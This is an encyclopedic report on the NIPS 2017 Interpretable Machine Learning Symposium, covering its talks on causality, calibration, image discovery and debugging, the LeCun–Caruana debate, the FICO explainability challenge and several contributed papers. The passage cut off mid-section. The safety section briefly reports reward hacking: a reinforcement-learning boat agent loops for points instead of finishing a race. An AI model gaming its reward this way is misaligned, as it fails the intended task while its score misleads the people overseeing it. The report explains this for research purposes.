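# The NIPS 2017 Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium: Organizers, Program and Papers

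## The organizers, the program and the invited talks

The Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium was held on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, during the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). Its subject was how well people can understand machine learning models, and whether they need to. Machine learning means fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

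By 2017 the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned numerical weights, had greatly improved image recognition, speech and language processing. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warned that using such models in medicine could be dangerous despite their accuracy, because nobody yet understood them. The organizers of the *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* at ICML, another large conference that year, wrote that opaque predictions did little to reassure decision makers. The symposium's official page, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, adds that engineers of self-driving cars need a way to understand rare but serious mistakes.

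Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output, though the speakers disagreed about the exact meaning. A black-box model is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex or because it is secret. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model that is interpretable by design, in a form people can read, such as a short rule list, a small tree or a formula. Or they can keep the black box and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of the trained model's behavior. *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets* (Wagstaff and Lee, 2018) cites LIME as a post-hoc method that trains a simplified model to mimic the original. Human evaluation tests explanations by measuring what people do or say when given them.

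### Organizers and call for papers

Five researchers organized the symposium. Andrew Gordon Wilson, then at Cornell University, worked on probabilistic models and also helped run the conference's workshop on Bayesian deep learning. Jason Yosinski, of Uber AI Labs, had led work on DeepVis, a 2015 tool that generates synthetic images to show what a network associates with a class. Patrice Simard, of Microsoft Research, worked on machine teaching, the study of how people without specialist training can teach a model a task. Rich Caruana, also of Microsoft Research, built readable models for medicine and had studied the reliability of neural networks' probabilities. William Herlands, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on machine learning for public policy.

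Wilson and Herlands had already run a workshop on interpretable machine learning for complex systems with Been Kim at NIPS 2016. Nuit Blanche's blog post *#NIPS2016* (2016) collects the abstracts. Many of the papers offered post-hoc explanations. Grad-CAM, for instance, highlights the regions of an image that matter for a network's prediction. A paper on automata argued that interpretability has no clear meaning until its objectives are stated.

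The 2017 event was a symposium, which had a broader scope than a workshop. In NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops* (2017), the chairs asked for symposia on a single broad theme suited to the main conference audience, and particularly wanted topics related to machine learning's effects on society.

Wilson sent the call for papers to the statistician Andrew Gelman, and Andrew Gelman's blog, in *Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), carried it in October. The organizers invited three kinds of submission:

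- methods designed to be interpretable from the start, such as rule-based methods
- methods that give insight into existing models
- perspectives for or against interpretability in general

Authors submitted extended abstracts of two to four pages, not counting references and supplementary material, and could leave their names on them. The deadline was Friday 20 October, and the organizers promised decisions by Monday 23 October, though a reader's comment under the post gives the notification date as 27 October. Either way, reviewers had time to judge whether a paper was relevant and plausible, but hardly to check a proof in detail or repeat an experiment. They could also see who had written it. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a result is right. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings index later published on arXiv, links to 25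 of the contributed papers.

### The program

The table combines two sources because no single public record has both the times and the speakers. NeurIPS published the start times, and hindupuravinash's *NIPS 2017* (2017), a list of conference resources on GitHub, gives the titles and speakers in order.

| Start (PM) | Program item |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Opening |
| 2:10 | Bernhard Schölkopf, "The role of causality for interpretability" |
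| 2:40 | Kiri Wagstaff, "Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets" |
| 3:10 | Kilian Weinberger, "The (hidden) Cost of Calibration" |
| 3:40 | Panel discussion, moderated by Rich Caruana |
| 4:30 | Victoria Krakovna, "Interpretability for AI safety" |
| 5:00 | Unknown; possibly contributed papers |
| 6:00 | Break |
| 7:00 | Jenn Wortman Vaughan, "Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" |
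| 7:30 | Jerry Zhu, "Debugging the Machine Learning Pipeline" |
| 8:00 | Debate and follow-up discussion |

The start times are firm, but I inferred which speaker had which slot. The pairing fits the timetable, which has six half-hour gaps for six invited talks, and the snack break that the chairs had planned from 6 to 7 PM for all symposia. The launch of the explainability challenge has its own event page, NeurIPS's *Explainability challenge introduced* (2017), but its time is unknown.

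The table lists Kilian Weinberger as the speaker for "The (hidden) Cost of Calibration", but the GitHub list has Schölkopf. This is almost certainly a copying error in the GitHub list, because the linked slide file has Weinberger's name, Weinberger was researching calibration at the time, and Schölkopf already had a talk that afternoon.

### Causality and scientific discovery

Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, spoke about what people can learn about the world from a model's patterns. The argument here comes from *Elements of Causal Inference*, the textbook he published with Jonas Peters and Dominik Janzing in late 2017, not from his talk.

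Most learning methods pick up statistical dependence, which has no direction. The textbook has an example with the altitude *a* and average temperature *t* of cities. Their joint distribution splits up equally well in two ways:

p(a, t) = p(a) · p(t | a) = p(t) · p(a | t)

A model can thus predict altitude from temperature or temperature from altitude. But raising a city would make it colder, while heating it would not change its altitude. Only p(t | a) describes a physical mechanism, so it should also hold in a country with a different mix of high and low cities, where p(a | t) would change.

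An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people who want to act on it. The organizers' case for interpretability has this problem. They suggested that reading the structure of a crime-prediction model could reveal what drives crime and so improve public policy. But if the model relies heavily on the number of police patrols, a reader might conclude that patrols cause crime, when in fact the police send patrols where crime is already high. Causal conclusions need either experiments or assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

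Wagstaff, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, had the more practical aim of finding the unusual images in a large archive and showing a scientist why each one stands out. *What's New?* (Wagstaff, 2018), the announcement of a January 2018 talk with almost the same title as the symposium talk, lists fresh impact craters on Mars and near-Earth asteroids as possible finds. The details below come from the paper that Wagstaff and Lee published later that year under the symposium talk's title.

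They started from DEMUD, an algorithm from the 2013 paper *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations Using DEMUD*. It keeps a compressed summary of the items it has already selected. At each step, it reconstructs every remaining item *x* from that summary as an approximation *x̂* and selects the item with the largest error ‖x − x̂‖. It then adds this item to the summary, so that similar items no longer produce large errors. The explanation for each selection is the difference x − x̂, the part of the item that the summary could not reproduce.

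With numerical data such as size or age, a person can read the leftover directly. With images, the leftover is a set of pixel values, and small changes in position or lighting obscure the content. Wagstaff and Lee therefore described each image by the activations of a neural network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 million photographs. Those activations are no easier to read, so a second network turned them back into pictures, one of the expected content and one of the novel content. In a collection of yellow objects such as bananas and lemons, the algorithm picked out a yellow flower with a dark center. The picture of its novel content showed the dark center but not the yellow.

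In this design, what is left over is the actual reason for the selection, so nobody has to guess the reason afterwards. However, the picture is one neural network's rendering of another network's activations and could distort them.

Wagstaff and Lee measured discovery by how quickly each method found new classes of image, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On 20 everyday classes of equal size, the best version scored 98.55, but random selection scored 96.35, which left little room for improvement. When half of the classes had only one image each, the gap widened, with scores of 81.98 and 63.94. On 6,712 images from the Curiosity rover on Mars, in 25 classes, the best version scored 92.75, random selection 76.33 and the same algorithm on raw pixels 69.17. This is a strong result because the network was trained only on pictures taken on Earth, and it most often labeled the Martian images "horned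 viper", "sandbar" or "tick" when used to classify them directly.

The explanations were useful even where the class label was not new. The algorithm selected one of the rover's sensors early on because of its shape, then selected it again in an image taken 772 Martian days later. The second explanation emphasized the color red because dust had since settled on the sensor.

Wagstaff and Lee concluded that explanations need not reduce performance, but their results support this only in part. The explanation for the flower came from a lower layer of the network than the one that worked best for discovering everyday classes, and on the 20 equal classes that lower layer did no better than chance (96.27). Wagstaff and Lee also judged the pictures by eye. A later paper on the method, *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019), added a user study.

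### Calibration

Weinberger, of Cornell University, turned from what a model has learned to how far a user can rely on its stated confidence. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes: of the cases given 70%, about 70% should turn out positive. For a classifier that reports a confidence in each answer, the condition is

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

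In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a paper from Weinberger's group, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argue that calibration helps interpretability because people have a natural feel for probabilities. If a network's predictions made with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time, a doctor who cannot follow its reasoning can still decide when to overrule it.

Suppose that a network makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It attaches 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The confident predictions are 15 points too high and the cautious ones are exact. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives the expected calibration error:

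0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are overconfident. On a standard set of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, further training reduces the loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's calibration got worse. Guo and colleagues do not claim a cause, but in their experiments deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks with weaker regularization, the constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

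Temperature scaling, the simplest method they tested, worked best on most of their data sets. It divides a network's raw scores by a single constant, which the user fits on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. In the example above, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a raw score of ln 9, or about 2.2. Dividing by 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to 75%, the true success rate. The 60% predictions fall to 55%, now 5 points too low, but the overall error drops from 9 points to 2. The network still gives the same answers, so its accuracy does not change.

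The "hidden cost" in Weinberger's title is probably a conflict with fairness, since calibration itself is so easy. This is an inference from the title, based on a paper that Weinberger co-wrote for the same conference, *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), which examined classifiers that must treat different groups of people equally. Earlier work had shown that a calibrated classifier cannot in general also have equal false-positive and equal false-negative rates across groups. The paper proved that calibration is compatible with only one such constraint, and that meeting even that one is no better than randomizing a share of an existing classifier's predictions. One reviewer for NeurIPS called the generalization new but "not entirely surprising".

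An example with two groups of 100 patients, half of them ill in each, shows the drawback. In group A, the model gives 50 patients a 90% risk and 50 a 10% risk. In group B, where it has poorer information, it gives 50 patients a 70% risk and 50 a 30% risk. These scores are calibrated, but ill patients receive an average score of 82% in group A and only 58% in group B, so the model overlooks illness more often in B. To equalize the groups while preserving calibration, one can pick three-quarters of group A at random and give them all a score of 50%, the overall rate of illness. This lowers the average for A's ill patients to 58%, but it helps nobody in group B and leaves most of group A without a useful prediction. Better data on group B would avoid this waste, but adjusting the scores cannot provide that data.

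### Safety and debugging

Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. This account of the argument relies on Krakovna's other work from 2016 and 2017, not on the talk. In a report on the previous year's conference, Krakovna (2016) counted the interpretability workshop among the events on near-term safety. A January 2017 survey of safety research by Mallah (2017), on which Krakovna gave feedback, has a heading for the interpretability of black boxes.

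In the same week as the symposium, Krakovna also spoke on reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward channel, the subject of a 2017 paper she wrote with Tom Everitt and others. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward signal is faulty, the agent may score highly while failing at the intended task. OpenAI had demonstrated this with a boat-racing game in which the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

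The score cannot reveal this kind of failure because the score itself is wrong. Anyone watching the boat game could see the problem, but where behavior is harder to judge from outside, examining what the agent has learned to pursue would provide separate evidence. The methods of the time were far from making this possible. Krakovna's own contribution to the 2016 workshop, with Finale Doshi-Velez, combined a recurrent neural network with a simpler, more transparent statistical model, and they tested the combination on text and medical records, not on agents with goals.

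Zhu, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, looked for faults in the pipeline that runs from collecting and labeling data to training a model and using its predictions. This account follows *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, which Zhu published with Xuezhou Zhang and Stephen Wright a few weeks after the symposium. A model may make a mistake because it learned correctly from bad examples, and in that case explaining its weights will not fix the mistake.

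The method needs a small number of trusted items, whose labels an expert has carefully verified. It then searches for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model get the trusted items right. The expert inspects these suspect labels before anyone corrects the data. For example, if a hiring model rejects qualified applicants from one region, a few verified cases from that region could lead the search to a batch of past decisions that a recruiter labeled wrongly. The search is difficult because each proposed change alters the model that training would produce, and it cannot find errors that don't affect the trusted items.

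Wagstaff and Lee found a similar use for their own method by accident. Mislabeled images contain unusual content for their class, so the algorithm tends to select them. In one early trial, it selected an image of a lion with a full mane that was labeled "tiger cub".

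## The debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability

The symposium ended with a debate. *Awesome Interpretable Machine Learning*, a list of resources (lopusz, 2017), gives the motion as "Interpretability is necessary in machine learning". NeurIPS had announced a moderated debate, with arguments on each side and questions after each argument.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and was a professor at New York University, argued against the motion, and Caruana argued for it. Simard and Weinberger also took part, although the official event page, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger. hindupuravinash lists all four, in the order LeCun, Weinberger, Simard, Caruana. That order would fit two teams, with Weinberger on LeCun's side and Simard on Caruana's, but the written accounts do not confirm this split.

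Both resource lists link to a recording of the debate. Written accounts give little detail. *My NIPS write up*, by datapythonista, a data scientist who attended the conference, describes the excitement about the debate and the "celebrities" on stage, but not who argued what. The fullest discussion began in January 2018, when the statistician Dan Simpson, who believed nobody had recorded the debate, criticized LeCun online based on a Twitter summary. A reader then looked into what LeCun had said and posted a correction as a comment. That comment, a second-hand account, is the main written source for LeCun's and Caruana's arguments.

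### Caruana's case: the patients with asthma

According to the reader's comment, Caruana's main point was that faults in testing show up only if people can interpret the results. The example was a model for pneumonia patients, which Caruana had described in detail that February.

In the mid-1990s, Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk ones treated at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. A rule-based model was less accurate, but people could read the rules it learned. One was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

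The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The team was fairly sure the neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use the network.

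Some invented numbers show why testing did not reveal the problem. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. Suppose also that 20% of them would die if the hospital sent them home. From the hospital's records, a model learns that

P(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%

The test patients come from the same records, so 5% of the asthmatic patients in the test set die as well, and the model passes. It is even well calibrated, the property that Weinberger had discussed that afternoon. But a hospital that is deciding whom to send home needs a different number:

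P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

The records contain few or no such patients. If the hospital follows the model and sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home, 200 die instead of 50. More test data of the same kind would only confirm the 5% figure more precisely.

An insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would be right to use the 5%. Caruana therefore argued that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for, and that they cannot judge this without seeing what the model has learned.

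Researchers at Microsoft and Cornell later improved an older statistical method, the generalized additive model, which gives each variable its own separate contribution. For a risk of death, such a model has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

where the log-odds are a rescaled probability. A doctor can plot each function *f* and see where it raises or lowers the risk. On the pneumonia data from the 1990s, the new model was as accurate as the team's best neural networks. It had learned the asthma pattern and two others that the rule-based model had missed: patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain also seemed to be at lower risk, presumably for the same reasons. If the team had corrected the neural network for asthma alone and put it to use, those two errors would have remained.

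Caruana proposes keeping such variables in the data and then editing their contributions. Deleting asthma does not solve the problem, presumably because a model can pick up the same pattern from related variables, such as a patient's medication.

The story is good evidence that an accurate model can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that reading a model is a reliable safeguard. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what everyone knew about asthma. A reader could miss a harmful pattern that looked plausible as easily as the test did.

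### LeCun's case: trust comes from testing

According to the same comment, LeCun's main point was that testing ultimately matters most. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, a discovery LeCun dated to about 1970. Doctors could rely on it because they had seen its effects on patients. By the same reasoning, people can trust a model based on its measured performance, and an explanation of how it works is welcome but optional.

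Simpson had a cruder version of LeCun's remarks, in which LeCun seemed to describe clinical trials as trying things out and hoping that not too many people die. Simpson called this "provably false". The reader corrected the account, saying LeCun had described trials that proceed in stages, starting with animals, and that researchers stop if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly successful. On the asthma example, LeCun conceded only that one has to be careful in testing. Someone, apparently Simpson, acknowledged in reply that relying on a short quotation was part of the problem, but objected that predictive AI had shown little sign of the design or ethics of clinical trials.

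The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because researchers in a trial observe patients who receive the treatment, but they usually test a machine learning model on records of what happened without it. A real trial of the pneumonia model, in which its predictions decided who went home, would have exposed the fault, and monitors would have stopped the trial once too many asthmatic patients had died. LeCun's standard can therefore catch this error only by harming patients, whereas researchers found it in the rule-based model before anyone was at risk.

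An easier test does not need a readable model. A tester can run the same patient's data through the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predicted risks. However, the tester has to think of asthma first. Caruana's team did not suspect heart disease or chest pain until they saw the pattern in the additive model about two decades later.

Testing can also miss rare faults. If a model makes no serious mistake in *n* independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 serious mistakes among a million users. Another commenter on Simpson's post argued similarly that if a tenth of the population takes a drug for four decades, small risks have real consequences, but no trial is sensitive enough to detect them. If a readable model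 is small enough for someone to check all of it, they can see a bad rule however rarely it applies.

LeCun took a similar position in another argument at the same conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for an influential older paper, had compared current machine learning to alchemy because researchers lacked a theory of why many of their methods worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, working inventions had almost always come before the theory. That dispute was about learning methods in general rather than whether people can follow a particular model, but the aspirin argument has the same form.

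datapythonista thought that the debate had overlooked a cost of this approach. Chris Olah and Shan Carter use the term "research debt" for the burden that poorly understood work places on later researchers, much as messy code slows down future programming. If they are right, interpretability is useful even where testing works perfectly, because it helps people build the next model. The write-up went further and doubted that deep learning's results would get much better without this kind of understanding. They did get much better, while the models remained hard to interpret, so LeCun's reading of history has held up well here.

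### Simpson's middle position

Simpson leaned towards Caruana's side, arguing that people who cannot interpret a model cannot sense-check its predictions. But Simpson thought the need for interpretability depends on how hard it is to get new data. In Simpson's fields, new data come at a scientific or human cost, or cannot be obtained at all. Simpson saw no reason for interpretability in a program that plays the board game Go, which can easily generate almost unlimited games. Simpson added that both this view and LeCun's reflected the problems each of them worked on.

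This explains much of the disagreement, because the motion did not specify an application. Go shows that interpretability is not always necessary, and the pneumonia model shows that ordinary testing is not always sufficient. The need for interpretability depends less on how hard it is to get data in general than on how hard it is to get data from the conditions that the model itself would create. The pneumonia team could have had unlimited records from the same hospitals and still missed the fault, because those records did not cover such conditions. A Go program can easily generate the data it needs by playing out the consequences of every decision, but collecting the equivalent data in a hospital would lead to patients' deaths.

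Simpson also criticized the organizers for holding an all-male debate and argued that they could have held an equally interesting one with no men. The rest of the program was more balanced. Three of the six invited speakers were women, and hindupuravinash lists Hanna Wallach, Suchi Saria and Wagstaff on the afternoon panel with Bolei Zhou and Zack Lipton. The debate's line-up is harder to excuse because several women with relevant expertise were speaking at the symposium that day.

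### Whether readable models cost accuracy

If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, there is little reason to accept the risks of the black box, whatever one thinks of testing. People who favored readable models disagreed about how often this happens. In his 2018 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most readable models, such as logistic regression, small trees and decision lists, are usually less accurate than deep networks, boosted trees and random forests. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University compared almost the same kinds of model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) and called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability. Rudin was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table of people's ages, incomes and debts, and assumed that the data was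 well prepared.

A public competition launched at the symposium tested this. FICO, whose credit scores most large US lenders use, released data on home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the value of a borrower's house. Entrants had to predict whether a customer would fail to repay on time over 24 months, and to explain their predictions. The news site Quartz named the competition's partners as Google, the University of Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT, UC Berkeley and UC Irvine.

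FICO had a legal reason to want explanations. US law requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a rejected applicant's credit score. FICO wrote that financial institutions could not adopt black-box models without explanations because they would not meet regulatory requirements. Lenders therefore needed some form of interpretability, however well a model performed in tests.

According to the call for entries, which OpenML reproduces, FICO's data scientists would judge the explanations qualitatively. When FICO announced the winners, it described a two-part empirical score that measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not have the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to go through. This was a form of human evaluation, but with experts instead of loan applicants. Neither part measured whether an explanation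 helps people find faults in a model, which was Caruana's main argument for having explanations.

A team from IBM Research won the FICO Challenge. Second place went to Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, two undergraduates who worked on the problem with Enrico Bertini over the summer of 2018, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. In *Fico-Challenge*, Gomez and Holter describe their entry as an interactive application. It shows how each of an applicant's values compares with the rest of the data and highlights those that mattered most to the decision. FICO also named a team from Duke among the winners.

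The Duke team, which included Rudin, decided against building a black box. The model that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe works like a paper scorecard. It first converts each of 23 variables into points with a series of thresholds. For a variable *x* where low values are a bad sign, the points might be

f(x) = 0.5 · [x < 10] + 0.3 · [x < 50] + 0.2 · [x < 75]

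where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. The weights here are invented. An applicant with *x* = 5 meets all three conditions and gets 1.0 points, one with *x* = 30 gets 0.5, and one with *x* = 80 gets none. Because no weight is negative, a higher *x* can never increase the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this kind of guarantee on several variables.

The model then groups the variables into ten subscales, such as late payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. It adds up the points in each group and converts each total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum and converts the result into one overall probability. A user can follow every step. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions were 1.973 points for late payments and 1.947 for how long the accounts had been open.

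Chen and colleagues reported that this model was as accurate as the black-box models they tried. Five years later, in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues tested it against their own models on the same data, which cover 10,459 borrowers. The table shows their results. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

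| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | Yes | 70.71% | 70.64% |
| Two rules | Yes | 70.92% | 70.62% |
| Shallow decision tree | Yes | 72.28% | 74.18% |
| Random forest of 140 trees | No | 73.77% | 79.82% |
| Deep decision tree | No | 74.12% | 74.46% |
| Duke's model | Yes | 74.12% | 81.01% |
| Neural network, first encoding | No | 74.10% | 80.59% |
| Neural network, second encoding | No | 74.75% | 81.40% |

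Davis and colleagues concluded that their neural network outperformed every other model, and their abstract puts the accuracy of simple explainable rules at 70–72%. The Duke model, which is separate from those rules, came within 0.63 percentage points of the best network. This gap amounts to about 12 borrowers in a test set of 1,973 and is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is nearly one point. The accuracy of the two neural networks differed by slightly more, even though the networks differed mainly in how the researchers encoded the input data. On this data set, the study largely supports Duke's claim.

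It also supports Caruana's view of the simplest models. The single rule classifies borrowers as bad risks if their external risk estimate, a number similar to a credit score, is below 72. It trails the best network by 4 points in accuracy and by almost 11 in AUC. The AUC gap matters to a lender that wants to rank applicants or charge them different rates, because one rule can only sort them into two groups. A richer model that people could still read lost almost no accuracy.

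The Duke model instead required expert labor. Davis and colleagues pointed out that someone who understands the variables has to sort them into sensible groups, and that such experts are not always available. They also noted that the external risk estimate may not itself be interpretable. An applicant can see exactly how many points the estimate added but not where it came from, so even a fully readable model can depend on an opaque input.

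Credit data are also a favorable case for readable models. The variables already have clear meanings, and a single rule captures most of what any of the models could predict. The result is weak evidence about how readable models would perform on images, speech or text, where a model has to learn useful features from the data.

Accounts of the competition differ. According to the abstract in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model. This is probably an exaggeration, because FICO described the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable, and it gave the Duke team an award. Chen and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the guidelines did not necessarily ask for a fully readable model.

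They also doubted that FICO would want an interpretable model. A company may prefer to keep its model as a "secret sauce", and regulations that require only an explanation of each decision give it little incentive to reveal more. Such explanations can mislead, as when a lender tells a rejected applicant that they have too many open accounts but the same model approves someone else with just as many. Applicants would be better off with a model they could read, but the lender chooses the model and may keep the black box even if an interpretable one is just as accurate.

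## Contributed papers on building and explaining models

The proceedings index lists 25 papers, all on arXiv, so the symposium may have accepted others. The index does not distinguish talks from posters. Four of the papers deal mainly with evaluation and trust, and the other 21 present methods and applications.

The call for papers invited both readable models and methods that give insight into existing ones. The best argument for a readable model is that people can check and correct every part of the model itself, whereas a separate explanation may describe something the model does not do. The best argument for explaining an existing model is that people often cannot replace it. A defendant cannot make a court use a different risk score, and in image recognition no readable model came close to the accuracy of neural networks.

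### Readable models

A short formula is one of the easiest models to read. In *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression*, Austel, Dash and colleagues (2017) looked for the simplest formula that fits a set of data. Most earlier methods evolved formulas by changing and recombining promising candidates, and could not guarantee that the result was the simplest.

Austel and colleagues write each formula as a tree, with operators such as + and √ at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. A solver then chooses the tree and its constants together:

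minimize the number of nodes in the tree

subject to Σ (predicted value / actual value − 1)² ≤ ε

Here ε is the error the user will tolerate. The solver divides the possible formulas into groups and calculates how simple the simplest formula in each group could be. It discards a group if that would be no simpler than the best formula found so far. When no groups are left, the best formula is certain to be the simplest one with the permitted operators and size. In the planet experiments, formulas could have at most 15 nodes.

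In these experiments, the solver had to predict a planet's distance *d* from its star, using NASA data on the orbital period *τ*, the star's mass *M* and the planet's mass. Kepler's third law gives the answer:

d = ∛(c · τ² · M)

The constant *c* is 1 when periods are in years, distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and masses are in multiples of the Sun's. A planet that takes 8 years to circle a star with the Sun's mass is therefore ∛(8²) = 4 times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun. With a 2% error limit, the solver returned Kepler's law for all three sets of planets. With a 5% limit it left out the star's mass for one set, and with 50% it returned formulas such as √τ. One run at 20% returned Kepler's law, but apparently only because the solver ran out of time, since a simpler formula it had found at 10% would also have met the 20% limit.

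The pendulum experiments had the same difficulty. The time of a pendulum's *j*th pass through its midpoint is almost exactly *j*√ℓ, where ℓ is its length in meters. With a 0.5% limit, two of the four data sets gave formulas that fitted measurement errors. With a 5% limit, all four gave formulas that ignored length, because the pendulums were all between 28 and 31 centimeters long. No single limit gave the textbook formula for all four sets. Austel and colleagues knew which formula was right, but someone looking for an unknown law would not, and the guarantee covers only the formula's simplicity.

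The method is also slow, even on small data sets. The planet runs that finished took 50 minutes on average, and two had not finished after six hours. *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) later took the same approach.

Most data do not follow a short formula, and a common alternative is a decision tree. It sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, and each answer leads to a different branch. Each branch is trained only on the cases that reach it, so the lower branches have little data. Boosting adds up many one-question trees, or stumps. Each stump is trained on all the data to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The combined model usually predicts better than a single tree.

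Luna, Eaton and colleagues (2017), in *Tree-Structured Boosting*, proved that these two methods are the ends of one scale. Their method grows a single tree in which every branch learns from all the cases, but with different weights. After each question, it multiplies a case's weight by

- 1 + λ if the case belongs in the branch
- λ if it does not

With λ = 0, cases outside the branch drop out, which gives an ordinary decision tree. With λ = 1, a case inside the branch counts twice as much as one outside it. After three questions, a case that was inside the branch every time counts eight times as much as one that never was. When λ is very large, the weights hardly differ, so all branches learn the same thing and the tree is equivalent to boosted stumps.

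Luna and colleagues tried the method on four medical data sets with 80 to 583 cases. On three of them, the lowest test error came from a value of λ between the extremes. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because they compared ten values of λ on the test data itself, and the best of several intermediate values will often beat the two extremes by chance.

It is also unclear how readable the trees are. They were ten questions deep, and a full tree of that depth has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A doctor could follow one patient's path but could hardly check the whole tree. Boosted stumps may be easier to check because each stump uses one variable, which makes their sum an additive model, the type whose curves Caruana's team plotted for pneumonia.

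In some of the other papers, a readable structure improved predictions. *Interpretable Vector AutoRegressions with Exogenous Time Series* (Wilms, Bien and colleagues, 2017) forecasts supermarket sales in 16 product categories from earlier sales, prices and promotions. Its method favors recent data and leaves out most possible effects, keeping only 8 of the 256 possible price effects. Its mean squared forecast error was 0.391, against 0.453 for a standard method that also drops weak effects. The data covered only 76 points in time, so a smaller model had less opportunity to fit noise.

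*An interpretable latent variable model for attribute applicability in the Amazon catalogue* (Rukat, Lange and Archambeau, 2017) presents a model that predicts which attributes a product should have by finding attributes that occur together, such as waist size and inseam length. The model beat a simple baseline in 17 of 19 product groups, but it gave bras only a 22% chance of having a cup size. Rukat and colleagues could explain this error. No other type of product has that attribute, so the model could not infer it from related products.

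*MinimalRNN* (2017) proposed a simplified recurrent network, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (2018) tested this network on predicting words in text, where it did slightly worse than two more complicated designs of the same size. Its perplexity, a measure of error, was 89.9, against 89.8 and 83.8 for the other two.

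A readable model can still describe the data poorly. Topic models sort the words in a collection of documents into readable themes, but they make statistical assumptions about word counts, and someone looking only at the themes could easily miss that the data violate them. *A Double Parametric Bootstrap Test for Topic Models* (Seto, Tan and colleagues, 2017) checks these assumptions by simulating new word counts from a fitted model and comparing how well the model fits the real and simulated counts. For foreign news in the *New York Times*, the real counts violated the assumptions in all ten trials when four years of articles were combined, but in none when the 2007 articles were tested alone.

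### Explanations of existing models

Caruana, who argued for interpretability in the debate, also helped develop a way to study models that outsiders cannot read. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited secret risk scores using only a table of people's details, their scores and what later happened to them, without needing to run new cases through the scoring model.

They train two readable additive models on the same people. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened. For each variable, they then calculate

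difference = contribution to the score − contribution to the actual outcome

A positive difference means that the score rates a characteristic as riskier than it turned out to be. If a score does not rise in step with actual risk, the researchers rescale it before calculating the difference.

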